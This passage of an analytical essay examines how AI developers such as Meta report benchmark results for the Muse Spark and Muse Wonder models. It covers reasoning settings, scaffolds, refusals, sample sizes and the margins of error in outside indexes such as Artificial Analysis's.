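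Some results rest on far less evidence. Meta tested Muse Spark's Contemplating mode on the three theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, with three solutions to each and human graders who didn't know whose work they were marking. On FrontierScience Research, Meta averaged eight of its own answers per question but took only one from Google's Deep Think, which it reached through the web interface. Using one answer makes Deep Think's score noisier but doesn't favour Meta on average, because a single answer is as likely to score too high as too low.

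Google took Gemini's score from outside testers on six of the 13 benchmarks it describes. Five came from the leaderboards of Scale AI, Vals AI, Artificial Analysis, Andon Labs and ARC Prize, and the sixth came from the researchers who built the agent benchmark Toolathlon. Meta used outside scores for its own model on two of 18 benchmarks. Outside scores protect readers against a test setup that favors the developer's model, which a confidence interval can't do. Google's model has no competitor on the longest version of MRCR v2, a test of recall from long texts, because the test doesn't fit into the other models' input.

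Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 goes further, with one appendix on scaffolds and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals. Both start on page 111, so the report, which is more than 110 pages long, spends at most a page on scaffolds. Meta also changed the reasoning setting it used for rival models, which affects comparisons. In April it used each model's highest setting, but in July it ran them "at high reasoning effort". If "high" is the name of the setting, GPT and Claude both had a higher one available.

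Meta also removed refusals and infrequent errors before scoring. If a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and answers 63 of the others correctly, it scores 70% under this rule and 63% if refusals count as failures. The first number better measures the model's knowledge, but the second is closer to what a customer gets. Epoch AI, by contrast, counted failed requests as wrong answers in its comparison of providers.

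Much of the July report concerns dangerous abilities, and a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to want a high score on those tests. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59.0% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Meta says it aimed for "maximum elicitation", meaning it tried to get the best possible performance from the model. Readers still have reason to check whether the setup made the model look weaker than it is.

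In its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the highest score at any reasoning effort. A table row that combines a Google average over five runs, a Meta score at the highest effort and an OpenAI maximum across effort levels therefore contains three different quantities, and the scaffolds may also differ.

### The Muse Wonder claim

On October 12, 2026, Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and said the series achieves state-of-the-art results on key benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. According to the French news site Le Recul, which went through the 13-page model card, Meta compared the models with Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 14 tests, with every rival at maximum effort. Ten of the tests are below.

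| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Superintelligence Index (Meta's own) | 59.1 | Opus 5.5, 55.2 | +3.9 |
| MemoryBench (Meta's own) | 85.5 | Opus 5.5, 81.5 | +4.0 |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 13.1 | Astra, 8.6 | +4.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 45.4 | Astra, 41.6 | +3.8 |
| Vals Finance Agent V2 | 59.1 | Fable 5.1, 58.9 | +0.2 |
| JobBench (professional tools) | 75.3 | Opus 5.5, 75.4 | −0.1 |
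| GDP.pdf (work with documents) | 33.2 | Astra, 34.2 | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0-AA | 57.1 | Opus 5.5, 59.6 | −2.5 |
| HealthBench Pro | 62.3 | Opus 5.5, 65.6 | −3.3 |
| OSWorld V2.1 | 78.4 | Opus 5.5, 81.8 | −3.4 |

Muse Wonder Full leads on both of Meta's own tests and on three of the other eight. This is only weak evidence that Meta's tests favor the model, because five leads spread at random across the ten tests would include both of Meta's own 22% of the time.

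The word "series" covers two models. Muse Wonder is available through Meta's programming interface, while Muse Wonder Full comes only with a subscription to Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, from $50 a month. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an audit by an automated news site, counts the results against Opus 5.5 across all 14 tests. Muse Wonder Full wins eight and loses six, while Muse Wonder, the model a company would build its own product on, wins five and loses nine. If each test were a coin toss between equally good models, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 would occur 79% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur 42% of the time. The table as a whole therefore doesn't show that either Meta model differs from Opus 5.5.

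Among the agent benchmarks, AutomationBench-AA provides the best evidence for Meta. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods document from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (the "AA" in the name), lists 657 private tasks for this benchmark, with one run per model. Because the tasks are private, the firm probably produced the scores itself, which would mean that all the models took the same test. If luck accounts for 40% of the variance, the 3.8-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real for these tasks. The lead is weaker evidence about business workflows in general, at 1.4 standard errors without pairing the models' results by task.

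Muse Wonder Full's 4.5-point lead over Astra on legal work is large relative to the scores, since it completed 50% more tasks. With one run per model and pass-or-fail scoring, an unpaired lead of that size would need about 365 tasks to be statistically significant. Its 0.2-point lead on financial analysis and 0.1-point deficit on JobBench are too small to count as real differences. On OSWorld V2.1, the test of computer use, Opus 5.5 is ahead by 3.4 points. The table includes no Google model. Meta can fairly say that its model has the highest listed score on some agent benchmarks, but not that it is the best agent for personal and professional work.

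The memory claim depends on a single benchmark that Meta wrote. Muse Wonder scored 85.6% on MemoryBench, ahead of Opus 5.5 (81.5%), Astra (81.4%) and Fable 5.1 (79.0%). The Stochastic Parrot notes that Meta's description of the benchmark doesn't give the number of questions, and without it nobody can calculate a margin of error. If each model answered a set of pass-or-fail questions once, a 4.1-point lead would become statistically significant at about 630 questions in an unpaired comparison, and a paired comparison might need half as many.

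The Stochastic Parrot also wrote its own 24-question recall test. Opus 5.5, Astra and two other models answered every question correctly. The request to Muse Wonder failed. A perfect score on 24 questions has a Wilson interval from 86% to 100%, so the test couldn't have confirmed or refuted a 4-point gap even if that request had succeeded.

On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0-AA, Meta's Muse Wonder Full trails Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark's 66 tasks three times, and the scores correspond to 113 and 118 successes in 198 attempts, respectively. A difference of five successes is too small to show which model is better, and it doesn't support a claim that Meta's is ahead.

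Muse Wonder Full also scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports from the model card that Meta ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code on this test. Giving each rival a scaffold made for it was generous, but it means the scores compare whole agents rather than models.

BridgeMind, a developer community, then asked Muse Wonder to program a 3D lava lamp with a glass shell, moving lava and lighting. The model produced a red cylinder, and BridgeMind accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on benchmarks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, replied that the team had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations, and the model card lists 3D tasks as a known weakness. One failure by the smaller of the two models can't establish that Meta tuned them to benchmarks. But such a gap could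 exist because, as Leiphone points out, programming agents learn largely from compilers and automated tests, which can't detect that glass looks like solid plastic.

Meta addresses the accusation in its announcement. It plotted scores on tasks it had targeted in the last stage of training against scores on tasks it hadn't. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Meta found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.3, would predict. This is the right kind of evidence, and few launch announcements include it. But both models are Meta's, so the plot doesn't show how rivals compare on unfamiliar tasks. The strength of this evidence also depends on how unfamiliar the tasks were, since a new software project is much closer to the training tasks than a lava lamp is.

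The next table sorts this evidence by the four statements inside a state-of-the-art claim.

| Statement | Agents | Memory | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is a good estimate | Supported on large outside tests | Cannot be told | Only with wide margins |
| The lead is real | Supported on AutomationBench-AA, for those tasks | Cannot be told | Unsupported on Terminal-Bench |
| All systems took the same test | Probable on Artificial Analysis' tests | Cannot be told | Unsupported on SWE-Marathon |
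| The lead belongs to the model | Probable if one tester used one scaffold | Cannot be told | Unsupported on SWE-Marathon |

### Nine tests in one index

Outside testers can answer some of these questions because they run every model under the same rules. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests.

| Test | Tasks | Runs | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
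| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (facts and hallucination) | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

Private tests make up 60% of the index. A reader can estimate its margin of error from the table. If test j has weight wⱼ and score sⱼ, and the errors are independent, then

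Var(index) = Σ wⱼ² Var(sⱼ)

If every test is pass-or-fail, a model scores about 50% on each, and luck makes up 40% of the variance, the index has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a margin of error of 3 points. Although the nine tests contain 5,156 tasks, the index is only about as precise as one run of a single benchmark with 1,080. Briefcase, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt together produce about 70% of the variance because they have few tasks but 40% of the weight, and the 3,000 factual questions can't offset that imprecision.

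If two models are compared on exactly these tasks, chance is the only source of error, and the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 2 points. A one-point lead on the index is therefore no reason to prefer a model. The real margins may be wider, since Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four scenarios. Treating Briefcase's score as pass-or-fail is also a simplification, because it is an Elo rating from pairwise comparisons.

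Vals AI prints a margin beside each score. For two scores in its *Muse Spark* (2026), the margin appears to be one standard error. The first, 59.55% ± 5.23, matches 53 successes on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. One standard error for that result is 5.2 points, while a 95% margin would be about 10. The second, 74.40% ± 1.95, matches one standard error on 500 tasks. Anyone who reads these margins as 95% intervals will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are.

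Vals AI used the default temperature and sampling settings and sent its requests to Meta's own service, which avoids the provider faults that Epoch AI found with open models. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, marks scores as verified when it has checked them on its semi-private set.

### Where outside scores agree with developers'

Outside tests sometimes reproduce a developer's number almost exactly, as the Center for AI Safety did with Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The outside result for Muse Wonder Full also resembles Meta's table. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports the scores on the Artificial Analysis index at launch: 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 56 for Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores support a claim that Muse Wonder Full is among the leaders, but not that it is first.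 Meta's table also omits Sonnet 5.5, which tied with Muse Wonder Full on the index.

Muse Spark did worse in outside tests in April. *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.4 at 41.6% and Muse Spark at 39.9%. Meta's much higher score was for Contemplating mode. On the firm's coding index, Muse Spark scored 47, behind GPT-5.4 (57), Gemini (56) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (51).

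In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark came first on HealthBench Hard, with 42.8% against 40.1% for GPT-5.4, and on the web research benchmark DeepSearchQA, with 74.8% against 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't contradict the outside scores, because the tests are different. In this case, an outside tester helped mainly by choosing the tests before knowing which ones Muse Spark would lead.

### What outside testers depend on

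Outside testers depend on developers for access to their models. Vals AI posted its Muse Spark results on the day of release. Artificial Analysis had a score for Muse Wonder Full within about a day, although Meta doesn't sell that model through its API, so Meta probably arranged the access. Four days after the launch, according to Le Recul, no other independent ranking had evaluated both models. A tester who takes fees from a developer also has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and should disclose who paid for a test.

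Outsiders also can't test a closed model while keeping their questions entirely to themselves, because they have to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the company could store them. The Stochastic Parrot had set its software to use only services that keep no data, and that setting blocked its request to Muse Wonder. A tester with private questions has to either trust the developer or leave the model out. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them.

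Different scaffolds can favour different companies' models, as already seen with SeeAct and Browser-Use, so testing every model in a common scaffold can skew the comparison. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not apply to every use, but calls it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. That may be right for a general ranking, but a company that will run Claude in Claude Code would learn more from a test of that combination.

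Indexes also change. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, a review published just after the late-October revision, Lambert (2026) argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than anyone knows how to build meaningful tests at the frontier. Testers therefore keep replacing the tests that models have mastered, and Artificial Analysis now lists 14 retired ones. If a harder test replaces one that counts for 10% of an index, and a model that scored 95% on the old test scores 45% on the new one, its index score drops by 5 points even though the model hasn't changed.

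Something similar seems to have happened even before version 5.0. In September, OpenAI's table gave GPT-6 Astra 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7 on an Artificial Analysis index. In October, Chen reported that Astra had 53 and that only Opus 5.5 scored above 56, so Fable 5.1 had 56 or less. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have become worse by eight points or more in a month, so the scores must have come from different versions or different indexes. Muse Wonder Full's 56 predates the late-October revision, so checking whether a newer model beats it requires scores for both on the same version.
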